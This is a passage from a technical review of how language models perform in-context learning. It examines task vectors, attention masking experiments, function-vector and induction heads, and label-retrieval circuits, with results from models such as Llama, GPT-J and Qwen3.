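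Such a head gives the demonstrations a nearly fixed total attention weight, however many there are. Extra examples can lower the variance by averaging out differences between examples, but they need not reduce the bias, because they do not shift weight from the rest of the prompt to the demonstrations. These heads are in the upper layers, and heads that gather task information in earlier layers may behave differently.

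The theorem also cannot explain the U-shaped TDNV curve, because it describes how one layer's output changes with K and has no variable for depth. It cannot simply be reapplied at each layer, because after the first layer the second demonstration's hidden states can contain information from the first, so the vectors are no longer independent.

### Wrong examples

Jiang and colleagues found that accuracy barely changes until about 40% of the demonstrations are wrong, then falls quickly. TDNV rises at every layer as the share of errors grows. When all the demonstrations are wrong and the labels have no relation to the inputs, TDNV no longer follows a U-shape across the layers.

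Accuracy can hold steady while the task information gets worse, because it counts only the model's top answer. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) shows this with Llama-2-70B on film reviews. Accuracy stayed fairly constant until 60% of the labels were random, but the probability the model gave to the correct answers was already clearly lower at 20%. (With two classes, a random label is right about half the time, so 60% random labels means about 30% wrong ones.)

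The 40% figure does not apply to every kind of error. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) tested four models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters on two tasks they could not do without demonstrations. In one, the model had to infer an arithmetic operation from worked examples. A single demonstration that followed a different rule lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58. The harm persisted even when seven demonstrations were correct and one was wrong, an error rate of only 12.5%.

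The likely reason is that these errors support a rival rule. If the hidden operation is addition, a demonstration that gives 12 for 3 and 4 is an example of multiplication, whereas a random letter pair such as "f→q" fits no familiar rule. When the wrong demonstration turned a correct answer into an incorrect one, Qwen3-4B's new answer followed the rival operation 81% of the time. The 40% figure is better understood as a tolerance for scattered errors.

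Jiao and colleagues could also read both operations from the hidden states with linear probes, most clearly in the early-to-middle layers. So a wrong example may add a second task to the gathered information as well as blur the first. TDNV cannot distinguish these effects because it reduces each layer to one number.

The model's answers may not change until much later layers. In *Overthinking the Truth* (2023), accuracy with false demonstrations diverges from accuracy with correct ones only at certain late layers, and removing GPT-J's late attention heads undoes most of the harm from false demonstrations. The paper hypothesizes that the model encodes whether a demonstration is correct only after those layers. This late divergence is compatible with a higher TDNV at every layer, since hidden states can differ for many layers before the difference affects the answer.

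*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* found that demonstrations with only incorrect labels still gave significantly better results than no demonstrations, although GPT-J's classification performance dropped by nearly 10%. Task recognition, which does not depend on how inputs are paired with labels, may be enough for classification, but not for telling next-letter from previous-letter prompts.

The quality of an example depends on more than its correctness. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and Yang (2026) changed the inputs of demonstrations while keeping each one a valid example of the task. Accuracy could still fall substantially, especially with smaller models and harder tasks.

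### Early and late errors

When Jiang and colleagues corrupted one demonstration at a time, errors later in the prompt lowered accuracy more than earlier ones and led to a higher TDNV at the final token. Jiang and colleagues also computed TDNV at the arrow inside each demonstration. A wrong demonstration raised TDNV most at the next demonstration's arrow, and the increase faded as more correct demonstrations followed.

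Dilution could explain this fading. An error in the second demonstration is one of two complete examples at the next arrow, but one of eight by the ninth demonstration. Dilution cannot explain the difference at the final token, because the prompt then contains one error among the same number of examples wherever the error is. The one-layer theorem does not explain this difference either, because the model's output in that theorem is a sum, which does not depend on the order of its terms.

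One cause is that attention can favour later positions. *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (2024) traces the bias to positional information, which raises the attention scores of later labels in Llama and GPT-J. In the Qwen3-4B heads that *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* examined, the score rises by 0.5 to 0.85 from the first label to the last. After softmax, the last label receives 1.6 to 2.3 times as much attention as the first, other things being equal.

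Such a preference does not necessarily bias the answers much. Other heads in Qwen3-4B push against the most recent label, and reordering the demonstrations leaves the model's average preference for the correct label unchanged. On half of the prompts, however, reordering changes the odds between the two labels by a factor of more than 2.7. *In-context Example Selection with Influences* (2023) found that an example's position had a small average effect in an older model, OPT-6.7B. Across all 24 orders of four examples, an example's estimated influence was about two percentage points larger in the last position than in the first.

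Causal order may make late errors more harmful. Tokens in later demonstrations can attend back to an early error, so its conflict with the other examples can be detected at many positions. If the error is in the last demonstration, only the query's tokens come after it. Blocking attention between demonstrations would help separate this explanation from a preference for later positions. If late errors still did more harm, that preference would be the more likely cause.

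## Do interventions confirm that the task is identified before the query is answered?

TDNV and early exit only observe a model at work. To find out whether later layers use the task information in the middle of the network, researchers have to change that information and see what happens to the answers. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, did this two years before TDNV, and the two-phase account largely goes back to their experiment. They proposed that a transformer T, given demonstrations S and a query x, works in two steps:

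T([S, x]) = f(x; θ), where θ = A(S)

In this proposal, a function A turns the demonstrations into a task vector θ without using the query, and a function f then applies the task to the query without using the demonstrations. The first L layers compute θ at the final token, and the remaining layers carry out f.

### Moving a task from one prompt to another

A transformer doesn't have to separate identifying the task from answering the query, so Hendel and colleagues put the two steps in separate runs. In their example, the task is to name the colour of a food and the real query is "Corn".

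1. Run the model on "Apple→Red, Lime→Green, Plum→", where "Plum" is a dummy query.
2. Copy the hidden state of the last arrow after layer L.
3. Run the model on "Corn→" alone, replace the arrow's hidden state after layer L with the copy, and let the remaining layers finish.
4. Repeat this for each L and keep the layer that gives the highest accuracy on a separate set of test prompts.

If the model answers "Yellow", the colour task must have come from the copied vector, since the second prompt has no demonstrations.

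The dummy query prevents a false positive. If the first prompt had ended in "Corn", the copied state might already have contained the answer, and the second run would only have had to output it. With "Plum", a state that already contained an answer would push the model towards "Purple". Task vectors from late layers work badly, probably partly because they contain the dummy query's answer and partly because few layers remain to process the real query. Hendel and colleagues also tried blocking attention to the query in the first run, but the model performed poorly.

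The experiments covered seven models from the LLaMA, GPT-J and Pythia families, with 2.8 billion to 30 billion parameters, on 18 tasks with one-token answers. Across models, the procedure kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy of ordinary prompting. With neither demonstrations nor a task vector, accuracy was only 10% to 20%. The differences between tasks were large, as these results for LLaMA 13B show.

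| Task | No demonstrations | Task vector | Ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Previous letter | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| To uppercase | 0.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| First item of a list | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Present to past tense | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| French to English | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.72 |

The uppercase and past-tense results are the most convincing, because the model almost never does these tasks unprompted. The list result is weak evidence, since the model gives the first item 77% of the time anyway. Results also vary between models. For converting capitals to lowercase, the task vector scored 0.94 in LLaMA 13B but only 0.46 in GPT-J, although both models scored 1.00 with an ordinary prompt.

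Accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in all the models, even though they had between 28 and 60 layers. *One Task Vector is not Enough* (Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina, 2026) later reported that the best layer was 15 of 32 in Llama-3-8B and 24 of 36 in Qwen-3-8B. These layers are 47% and 67% of the way through their models, so "the middle" is only a rough guide.

In a second experiment, Hendel and colleagues left the demonstrations in place and inserted a vector for a different task. With next-letter demonstrations and an uppercase vector, the model gave the uppercase answer 77% of the time. With past-tense demonstrations and a vector for the "-ing" form, it gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. The model mostly followed the vector even though its later layers could still attend to the demonstrations. Some of the other 23% of answers in the uppercase test may reflect the demonstrations.

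They also applied the output layer to the task vectors to see which words scored highest. For French to English in LLaMA 13B, the top 20 tokens included "English" and "translate", neither of which appeared in the prompt. But they also included "Mason" and "Santi", and the same test on Pythia 12B gave mostly common words such as "in" and "and". For country to capital, GPT-J's list was mostly cities, which suggests that the vector encodes the type of answer as much as the rule. A task vector can work even if the output layer doesn't turn it into meaningful words, so the insertion results are much stronger evidence.

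Those results show that one hidden state at one token is enough for the later layers to do the task. The real query's tokens had no access to the demonstrations, so the model could do the task without task information at those tokens. In an ordinary prompt, though, both the query's tokens and the final token may carry task information.

The experiment also doesn't show that the first L layers ignore the query. The arrow could attend to "Plum" in all of them, and the copied state may contain information about plums that the later layers ignore or overwrite. In an ordinary prompt, the model could start processing "Corn" while it is still identifying the task. The poor results when Hendel and colleagues blocked attention to the query hint that the early layers need information from it, although a final token that can't attend to the query is also unlike anything in the model's training.

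### Hiding the demonstrations from later layers

*Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?* (Sia, Mueller and Duh, NeurIPS 2024) keeps the real query in the prompt and blocks all attention to the demonstrations from layer l onward. It does this by adding −∞ to their attention scores, which gives them zero weight in the softmax. The model then has to rely on what the other tokens gathered from the demonstrations before layer l. Raising l step by step shows up to which layer the model needs access to the demonstrations.

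The tasks were translation between English and French and writing Python programs. Prompts contained five demonstrations, marked only with "Q:" and "A:" so that the labels would not reveal the task. Some prompts also contained an instruction, such as "Translate French to English", which Sia and colleagues either left visible or masked along with the demonstrations.

| Model | Task | Approximate layer where performance levels off |
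|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | Translation | 25 |
| BLOOM 3B | Translation | 15–20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | English to French | 16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | French to English | 13 |
| StarCoder2 3B | Code | 19 |
| StarCoder2 7B | Code | 20–23 |

The three translation models have 30 to 32 layers, so the point comes about halfway through Llama 3.1 but more than three quarters of the way through GPT-Neo. Sia and colleagues could not explain this difference by model size or architecture. An instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 levelled off at about the same layers as the base model.

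In Llama 3.1, translation quality rose from almost nothing to nearly its maximum within a few layers. Sia and colleagues interpret this as the model recognising the task. However, the rise may be steep partly because earlier words in a translation influence later ones. Once the model has produced one French word, that word is evidence that the output should be French, and masking does not hide it. A small improvement in the first word could therefore produce a large improvement in the whole sentence. On code, which Llama 2 wrote poorly, the change was gradual.

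In GPT-Neo and BLOOM, performance levelled off at about the same layer regardless of the number of demonstrations. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, more demonstrations lowered TDNV at every layer. The two results are compatible if extra demonstrations make the task information more precise without making it available at an earlier layer.

The finding has a practical use, because a model could stop processing the demonstrations once it no longer needs them. With n layers, k demonstrations about as long as the query, and a cut-off after layer r, the saving is roughly

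(n − r)/n × k/(k + 1)

For Llama 3.1, with 32 layers, a cut-off at layer 14 and five demonstrations, this is 18/32 × 5/6, or about 47%.

When the query was masked instead of the demonstrations, performance began to recover only if the mask started at a much later layer, and it often levelled off just a few layers before the output. In an earlier version of the paper, Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) also masked the entire input, leaving only the text that the model had already generated. GPT-Neo and the original LLaMA 7B then never matched their normal performance, wherever the mask began.

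This comparison is the study's best evidence for two phases. On its own, the finding that the demonstrations become unnecessary at layer 16 could mean that the model has already computed the answer by then. But the query remains necessary until a later layer, so the model must still be working on the answer after layer 16.

Masking from layer l onward finds the last layer at which access to the demonstrations or the query matters, not the first layer at which the model uses them. This result therefore doesn't show that the model starts using the query only after it has identified the task. For example, a model that reads the demonstrations in layers 1 to 16 could read the query in layers 17 to 28 or in layers 1 to 28, and the two masks would give the same curves in either case. Distinguishing these cases would require blocking the query in the early layers and restoring it later.

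Even if performance holds up under masking, the model may normally still read the demonstrations in later layers. It may gain nothing from them, or other information may make up for their loss. This may explain an apparent conflict with Jiang and colleagues' saliency maps, in which the important links don't run mostly to the final token until layer 17. If many of those links start at the demonstrations, cutting them should hurt performance. However, the maps are for a different model and much simpler tasks.

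*Internal Chain-of-Thought* (2025) applies the same masking method to two-step tasks. Masking from an early layer tends to make the model output the result of an intermediate step, while masking from a later layer leaves the final answer correct. The paper concludes that the model identifies the rule for the first step at an earlier layer than the rule for the second. A single "recognition layer" may therefore exist only for simple tasks.

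### Does clearer task information lead to better answers?

If the later layers depend on task information from the earlier ones, a model should do better when that information is clearer. Han, Song and colleagues tested this in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* with a measure called task decodability. They took 100 hidden states per task from the token just before the answer and predicted each state's task as the most common one among its ten nearest neighbors. The score is the share of correct predictions at the layer where the task is easiest to identify.

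The tasks were deliberately similar. In one set, the model had to find the first noun, verb or other part of speech in a sentence. In the other, it had to apply a hidden logical operation, such as AND or XOR, to two five-digit binary numbers. The binary tasks avoid much of the vocabulary problem with Jiang and colleagues' letter tasks, because their prompts all contain the same kinds of symbols. Both sets had a control task with random answers.

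In Llama-3.1-8B, AND, OR, nouns and pronouns formed distinct groups when the prompt had enough demonstrations. XOR, XNOR, adjectives and prepositions overlapped with the random control. Accuracy was generally higher on tasks with higher decodability, and Han and colleagues found the same relationship in Llama-3.1-70B and three Gemma-2 models. Decodability and accuracy also rose together during the training of OLMo-7B.

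A correlation like this could arise because some tasks are easier in every respect. Han and colleagues therefore replaced hidden states in Llama-3.1-8B with the average state for the correct task. This improved performance by up to about 14% on tasks with well-separated groups, but by only about 2% on overlapping ones. Inserting the average state of the random control reduced performance by up to about 15% on the well-separated tasks and 6% on the overlapping ones.

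They got a clearer result in their small transformer trained on four kinds of linear regression. Partway through training, its hidden states formed two groups, one for the first kind and one for the other three. Replacing a state with the average state for another kind in the same group raised the error only a little, but using an average from the other group raised it sharply. Once all four kinds had separated, every mismatched replacement raised the error substantially. The later layers had evidently learned to process each group differently.

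Han and colleagues also fine-tuned either the first ten or the last ten layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and separately tried prompts that gave a stronger signal of the task.

| Condition | Decodability, parts of speech | Accuracy, parts of speech | Decodability, binary operations | Accuracy, binary operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
| First ten layers fine-tuned | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
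| Last ten layers fine-tuned | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |
| Stronger prompt | 0.97 | 34.4% | 0.90 | 57.2% |

Fine-tuning the first ten layers helped far more than fine-tuning the last ten, as the two-phase account predicts. Decodability was measured around layers 13 to 15, before the last ten layers begin, so training those layers could not change it.

The rest of the table gives less support to the idea that task information explains performance. On parts of speech, the stronger prompt raised decodability to 0.97, slightly higher than fine-tuning the first ten layers did, but accuracy was only half as high as with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning must have taught those layers something besides how to distinguish the tasks. On binary operations, training the last ten layers raised accuracy by 40 percentage points without changing decodability, so a large part of the original problem was in applying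 the operation. Training early layers also has an advantage because it changes the input to every later layer.

Sia and colleagues found a similar pattern with a much lighter form of fine-tuning, which added a small set of trainable weights to one layer of Llama 3.1 at a time. With 800 sentence pairs, training for translation worked best in the layers just before the point where the model could do without demonstrations. With 400 pairs, only layers around 10 to 15 worked well for translation into English, and none worked for translation into French. They think so little data could teach the model only to recognise the task, not how to translate, which makes this a more specific test than full fine-tuning.

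A model does not need to identify the task when one procedure solves several tasks. Han and colleagues trained another small transformer on several families of regression problems. It did well on three of the families even though its hidden states for them overlapped heavily, and removing attention heads one by one suggested that it used the same heads for all three.

### What a single vector can carry

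A task vector compresses all the demonstrations into one hidden state, which may not be enough to represent some tasks. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, conjecture that an inserted task vector acts like a single demonstration formed as a weighted sum of the original ones. They derive this for a simplified transformer without softmax and then look for its consequences in real models.

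Their main test is a task that has to work in both directions. In "a→A, B→b, c→C, D→?", the model must swap the case of each letter. Let the vector x stand for a and y for A, with x = (1, 0) and y = (0, 1). In the simplified model, a demonstration with input p and output q contributes the matrix qpᵀ, which turns a new input r into q multiplied by p·r. The demonstrations a→A and A→a together give

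W = yxᵀ + xyᵀ

so Wx = y and Wy = x, and the model swaps the two letters correctly.

Now combine the demonstrations into one, with weights β₁ and β₂. The input becomes β₁x + β₂y and the output becomes β₁y + β₂x. The new matrix gives

for a: β₁(β₁y + β₂x)

for A: β₂(β₁y + β₂x)

These outputs differ only in length. If β₁ is larger, the model answers A to both letters and is right half the time. If the weights are equal, it cannot choose between the cases. Dong and colleagues prove more generally that a matrix built from one demonstration can swap x and y only if y = x or y = −x. All the matrix's outputs lie on one line, so y must be a multiple of x. Swapping twice must return the original, so that multiple must be 1 or −1.

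Llama-7B behaved much as this predicts. With an ordinary prompt, it scored 1.00 on converting letters to uppercase, converting them to lowercase, and swapping their case. With a task vector, it scored 0.91 and 0.99 on the first two tasks but only 0.55 on swapping, where it often gave the right letter in the wrong case. Accuracy on swapping between the present tense and the "-ing" form dropped from 0.80 with an ordinary prompt to 0.41 with a task vector. Translation in both directions also got worse, but this is weaker evidence because accuracy was already low with ordinary prompts (0.54 for English and French).

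The task vector clearly fails on case-swapping, but the proposed explanation seems too strong. A matrix whose outputs all lie on one line could not capitalise 26 different letters either, yet the task vector did so with 91% accuracy. The real model must be using what it learned about letters in training. The vector may supply a direction of change, such as "from lowercase to uppercase". This would also fail on swapping, because a and A need opposite changes.

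Dong and colleagues report two exceptions, antonyms and copying. On antonyms, the vector scores 0.73 and an ordinary prompt scores 0.83. They explain this by the case y = −x, but "give the opposite" is also a single familiar instruction that works in both directions. Copying leaves the input unchanged.

Experiments on Llama-13B by Dong and colleagues (2026) suggest that a task vector is better than a typical demonstration. On linguistic tasks, accuracy was 85% with a vector and no demonstrations, and 56% with one real demonstration. This fits the final version of their paper, which describes task vectors as "representative demonstrations". Inserting several different vectors helped only a little. In prompts with four demonstrations, accuracy on two-way tasks was 67.2% without vectors, 70.4% with one at the last arrow, and 72.5% with one at every arrow.

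Tikhonov and colleagues tried task vectors on a much wider range of tasks. They turned a collection of written instructions into 3,096 tasks, including translating sentences, classifying topics and rewriting text, with 30 examples each. Six examples served as demonstrations, a seventh supplied the dummy query and an eighth was the test. Because many tasks have no single right answer, another language model scored the outputs from 0 to 10. Its scores agreed well with a human's on a sample of 50.

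Accuracy again peaked at an intermediate layer, but the vectors were much less effective than in Hendel and colleagues' tests. The average correctness score in Llama-3-8B stayed below 3 out of 10 at every layer. They worked well for single-step tasks, such as turning "It's crucial to save water" into "Save water." The vectors mostly failed on tasks with several parts, such as labelling every word in a sentence with its part of speech, even when the model could do those tasks from ordinary demonstrations.

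Tikhonov and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B to convert 100 descriptions of cars into a fixed format that listed the colour, city and car model. A task vector at the arrow made almost no difference, and the average probability of the correct colour was 0.02 with or without it. They then took hidden states from inside a demonstration's output and inserted each one at the corresponding place in the new output. The probability of the correct answer rose from 0.02 to 0.61 for colour, from 0.54 to 0.93 for city, and from 0.39 to 0.83 for car model.

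These gains are informative because the demonstration and the new description had different colours, cities and models, so the vector could not simply supply the answer. The gains for the field names are uninformative. The probability of the word "color" rose from 0.00 to 0.81, but "color" was also the next word in the demonstration, so the inserted state may just have contained it. A dummy query is meant to prevent this problem.

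Hendel and colleagues noted that their one-token answers might not represent longer outputs, and the car experiment supports this concern. Each new output token starts another column of hidden states, where the model can gather the information for that part of the task. Within each column, the model may still identify the subtask before it fills in the answer.

### When training produces a task vector

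A model can learn well in context without a usable task vector. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* examines small transformers trained from scratch, mostly on linear regression. The researchers took vectors from the tokens of earlier outputs, before the model had read the next input, so the query could not influence them. This makes the test stricter than one with a dummy query.

In a three-layer model, the vectors reduced the squared error from about 1.2, the level of random guessing, to about 0.25, which was still somewhat worse than ordinary in-context learning. The best vectors usually came from the second layer. They appeared only when each output directly followed its input, with no separator between them. In large language models, by contrast, task vectors are usually found at the arrow separating input from output. The paper suggests that large models have learned what an arrow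 means and use it to summarise the task, whereas for a small model trained on numbers it is only an extra token.

More layers did not make the vectors clearer. In linear regression models with four or more layers, the task information tended to spread over several layers. In some models, the vectors were clearest after about four demonstrations and became less distinct as the prompt grew. An eight-layer model learned the tasks in context, but its vectors worked hardly better than chance. A model may therefore have gathered information about the task even when no task vector is found, since the information may be spread over several layers or tokens.

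The researchers then trained models to form a task vector at a chosen layer. They added a loss term that penalised errors on a query given without examples, when the model received the hidden state from that layer. Ordinary in-context learning stayed about as accurate as before, and the vectors became almost as effective as full prompts. On a task with discrete numbers, these models also performed better when the rule changed partway through the prompt. The method worked well only when the chosen layer was in the middle of the network or later, because the first layers could not produce an effective task vector.

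## Which components gather the task information and combine it with the query?

Hendel and colleagues' experiments show that one hidden state at the final token can carry a task, but not how the task information reaches that token. In a transformer only attention moves information between tokens, so researchers have mostly looked for the attention heads responsible. Consider a prompt that sorts restaurant reviews using made-up labels:

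Cold soup → bar, Lovely evening → foo, Rude waiter → bar, Perfect pasta → foo, Never going back →

The answer is "bar", the label for complaints. To produce it, the model has to connect each label with the review before it, recognise the last review as a complaint, and get "bar" to the final arrow.

### Label tokens as anchors

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, traced the gathering of task information to the label tokens. They compared links into the labels, links from the labels to the final token, and all other links, using the saliency score that Jiang and colleagues later applied to letter tasks. In GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model, the links into the labels were strong in the first layers of text classification prompts and then faded. The links from the labels to the final token dominated in the deeper layers.

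They then stopped the label tokens from attending to anything before them. Doing this in the first five layers changed the model's output far more than doing it in the last five or isolating random non-label words. In a third test, they replaced the full demonstrations with only the labels' precomputed hidden states. The model ran 1.8 times as fast with little loss of performance, so these hidden states must contain most of what it needs from the demonstrations.

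The evidence for the later reading step is weaker. In deep layers, the final token's attention to each label predicted the model's answer with a score near 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But this attention could also result from an answer the model had already computed in earlier layers. The result also doesn't show whether the final token combines information from all the labels or uses only those that match the query.

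### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the heads that bring task information to the final token. Their method ranks every head by its effect on the answer:

1. Run the model on many correct prompts for one task, and average each head's output at the final token.
2. Shuffle the labels in the prompts, so that the demonstrations no longer show the task.
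3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1.
4. Record how much the probability of the right answer rises, and average this gain over prompts and tasks.

For head a, the gain on one prompt is

gain(a) = p(right answer | shuffled prompt, a replaced by its average) − p(right answer | shuffled prompt)

GPT-J has 448 heads, and Todd and colleagues kept the ten with the highest average gain. These heads sit mostly in the early-middle layers and attend mainly to the outputs of the demonstrations, which fits the anchor account. The sum of their average outputs for a task is its function vector. Adding this vector to the final token's hidden state about a third of the way through the network gave these results, averaged over six tasks:

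| Model | Prompt | Accuracy without vector | Accuracy with vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Shuffled labels | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-J | No demonstrations | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | Shuffled labels | 52.3% | 96.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | No demonstrations | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The test included only queries that the model answers correctly with ten real demonstrations, so the last column shows how much of an existing ability the vector restores. Choosing heads makes a large difference. When Todd and colleagues added the average of the whole hidden state instead, GPT-J reached only 9.5% without demonstrations. (This doesn't mean that task vectors are weak, because Hendel and colleagues replace the hidden state instead of adding to it.)

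Function vectors also work in ordinary sentences. After 'The word "x", means', GPT-J gave the opposite of the word 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% of the time with it. The effect drops sharply if the vector is added at a late layer, so the vector seems to trigger a computation in the layers that follow rather than push the output directly towards certain words.

The averaging in step 1 limits what this method can find. Suppose a head reads the four labels in the restaurant prompt and gives each matching label a weight of 0.4 and each of the others 0.1. If b and f are the vectors it copies from "bar" and "foo", its output is

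for a complaint: 0.8b + 0.2f

for a compliment: 0.2b + 0.8f

averaged over both: 0.5b + 0.5f

Inserting this average favours neither label. The head could be essential for choosing between "bar" and "foo" and still score low, because averaging removes that choice. The ranking therefore favours heads whose output is useful whatever the query.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads without patching, by how far their output on a task's prompts departs from their average output on a body of text. The ranking was stable, with seven to ten of the top ten heads recurring across different sets of prompts. But a head can behave unusually without affecting the answer, so an intervention is still needed to confirm that the top-ranked heads affect it.

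### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Before function vectors, the leading explanation of in-context learning was the induction head. When a token repeats, an induction head attends to the token that followed its first occurrence and copies it. In "cat hat dog cat", it would predict "hat". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that these heads are the main source of in-context learning. However, at the last arrow of the restaurant prompt, a head that matches identical tokens attends to what followed all four earlier arrows and copies "bar" and "foo" equally. To choose "bar", it would have to match the kind of review instead of the token.

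Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To identify induction heads, they gave each model a sequence of 50 random tokens twice in a row and measured how strongly each head attended from a repeated token to the token after its first occurrence. They identified function-vector heads using the method of Todd and colleagues. The top 2% of heads on the two measures did not overlap in seven of the models, and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. The scores were still related, since the top heads on one measure typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other.

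Yin and Steinhardt tested models on 19 tasks after removing 1% to 20% of their heads, by replacing each head's output with its average. Removing induction heads did more harm than removing random heads, mostly because some induction heads also scored highly as function-vector heads. When the top 2% of function-vector heads were left in place, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters did no more harm than removing random ones. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still caused a large drop in accuracy. The two kinds of head mattered about equally in the smallest model, and the gap between them grew with model size.

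Part of the conflict with the older research comes from what each study measured. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* measured in-context learning as the difference between a model's prediction error at the 50th token of a text and at the 500th. This captures how well the model uses earlier text to predict later text, which is a much broader ability than doing a task from ten examples. In the larger models Yin and Steinhardt tested, removing induction heads hurt this measure more than removing function-vector heads did.

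In *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, Yang and colleagues removed the top 10% of induction heads from Llama2-70B, and accuracy on classification tasks fell from 80.57% to 2.50%. Removing the same number of random heads left it at 79.13%. This seems to contradict Yin and Steinhardt, but Yang and colleagues identified induction heads by how strongly the heads attend to the demonstrations' labels on the test prompts, not by their behaviour on random tokens. Function-vector heads also attend mainly to the demonstrations' outputs, so the removed heads probably include many of them.

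An accuracy of 2.50% is also far below random guessing, which would give about 17% even on the dataset with six labels, so the model must have mostly stopped producing labels. Those heads therefore supply the set of possible answers as well as any information about which one is right.

Yang and colleagues also removed the top 10% of previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one and are common in early layers. This lowered accuracy to 33.11%, mainly by making queries with different labels less separable. Removing the label-reading heads, which act later, had mainly affected alignment with the output layer.

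With two labels A and B, the model prefers A when

(E_A − E_B)·h > 0

where h is the last hidden state and E_A and E_B are the output layer's vectors for the labels. Complaints and compliments may be far apart in the hidden space but on the same side of this boundary, in which case the model prefers the same label for both. Llama2-70B is close to this situation without demonstrations. Its hidden states separate the queries almost as well as with demonstrations, although accuracy is about 80 percentage points lower. Some of that gap must again come from the model not knowing which words to use as labels.

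The formula also shows why a function vector needs the layers after it. Adding the same vector v to every query's hidden state adds the same amount, (E_A − E_B)·v, to every score. This can favour one label overall but cannot move the scores for complaints and compliments in opposite directions. A head that copies different labels for different queries can do that directly.

### Reading the labels that match the query

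Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* that models classify by retrieval. First, the model summarises each input at the token before its label, such as the colon in "Label:". Next, it merges this summary into the label token. Finally, it compares the query's summary with those stored at the labels and copies the labels whose summaries match best.

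Much of the evidence comes from reading hidden states with linear classifiers. In Llama 3 70B, a classifier trained on the colons could partly recover the input's class from the label token, even when the label was wrong. The model had evidently copied the summary whether or not the label was correct. To test whether the links matter, Cho and colleagues cut them in every layer of Llama 3 8B. With four demonstrations and no cuts, the model's accuracy was 68.55%.

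| Link cut | Change in accuracy (points) | Change with as many random links cut |
|---|---|---|
| From each demonstration's text to its colon | −30.60 | −1.61 |
| From the query's text to the final colon | −28.38 | −0.55 |
| From each demonstration's colon to its label | −3.42 | −0.18 |
| From the labels to the final colon | −10.22 | −0.06 |

The last row only partly supports retrieval. Removing the demonstrations lowers accuracy by 17.90 points, so the links from labels to the final token account for a little over half of the demonstrations' benefit, and the rest must come through other routes. The merging step seems even less essential, since removing it lowers accuracy by only 3.42 points. Cho and colleagues suggest that several mechanisms run in parallel. They found that cutting the links between the colons also lowers accuracy slightly, and that more than half of the heads that read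 labels do not favour labels that match the query.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* tests retrieval much more directly. It uses pairs of prompts that are identical except for one sentence or label, and moves activations from one to the other. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers numbered from 0, the restaurant prompt would go through roughly these steps:

1. In layers 1–9, heads at each label look for earlier copies of the same label.
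2. In layers 10–23, about twenty heads at the label tokens read the reviews. The hidden state at "bar" comes to contain "complaint" as well as "bar".
3. In layers 22 and 23, two heads at the final arrow write the class of the query, which is also "complaint".
4. In the upper layers, mostly 21–29, about ninety heads at the final arrow match this class against those at the labels and copy "bar".
5. In layers 30–35, other heads and the feed-forward networks turn the copied information into scores for the next token.

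Attention matches keys but copies values, so it should be possible to distinguish the two kinds of information at a label token, as the paired prompts do.

| Change to the prompt | Activations moved, layers 21–29 | Share of the effect they carry |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the two labels everywhere | Values at the label tokens | 86% |
| Replace one demonstration's sentence with one of the other class | Keys at the label tokens | 82% |
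| Replace the query with one of the other class | Attention outputs at the final token | 83% |

The keys hold the class that the heads match, and the values hold the label that they copy. Replacing a demonstration's sentence with another of the same class had almost no effect, so the class matters, not the exact wording. The two heads in step 3 carried 40% of the effect of changing the query. When the researchers fixed the attention query vectors in layers 24–29 at their original values, about three quarters of that 40% disappeared. Information about the query therefore affects the answer mainly by changing what later heads attend to.

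Removing 20 of the heads in step 4 roughly halved the odds of the right label over the wrong one, while removing 20 random heads made no clear difference. No single head was necessary. Amplifying three of the 20 did not make up for removing the other 17, so the heads contribute different things.

The first step explains why retrieval works poorly when no label in the prompt repeats. The model retrieved the right label only about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, compared with 60% to 80% with two and 96% with six. It can still retrieve a label that appears only once, as long as the other labels repeat. If no label repeats, the retrieval heads spend most of their attention on the first token of the prompt. A signal that a label has repeated shifts their attention away from that token. Artificially adding this signal raised the margin for the right label, but only a quarter to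 a third of the gain passed through the query vectors of 20 retrieval heads, and the other routes are unknown.

SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B have the same division between keys and values, though neither relies on just two heads to represent the query. The evidence covers short sentences with mostly two classes and up to 12 demonstrations. Even in this setting, the first set of 79 heads the researchers identified kept only about 60% of the margin when they were the only ones active at the final token. A larger set of 189 heads did better than the intact model, partly because some of the excluded heads work against the answer.

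### Combining the examples into a summary

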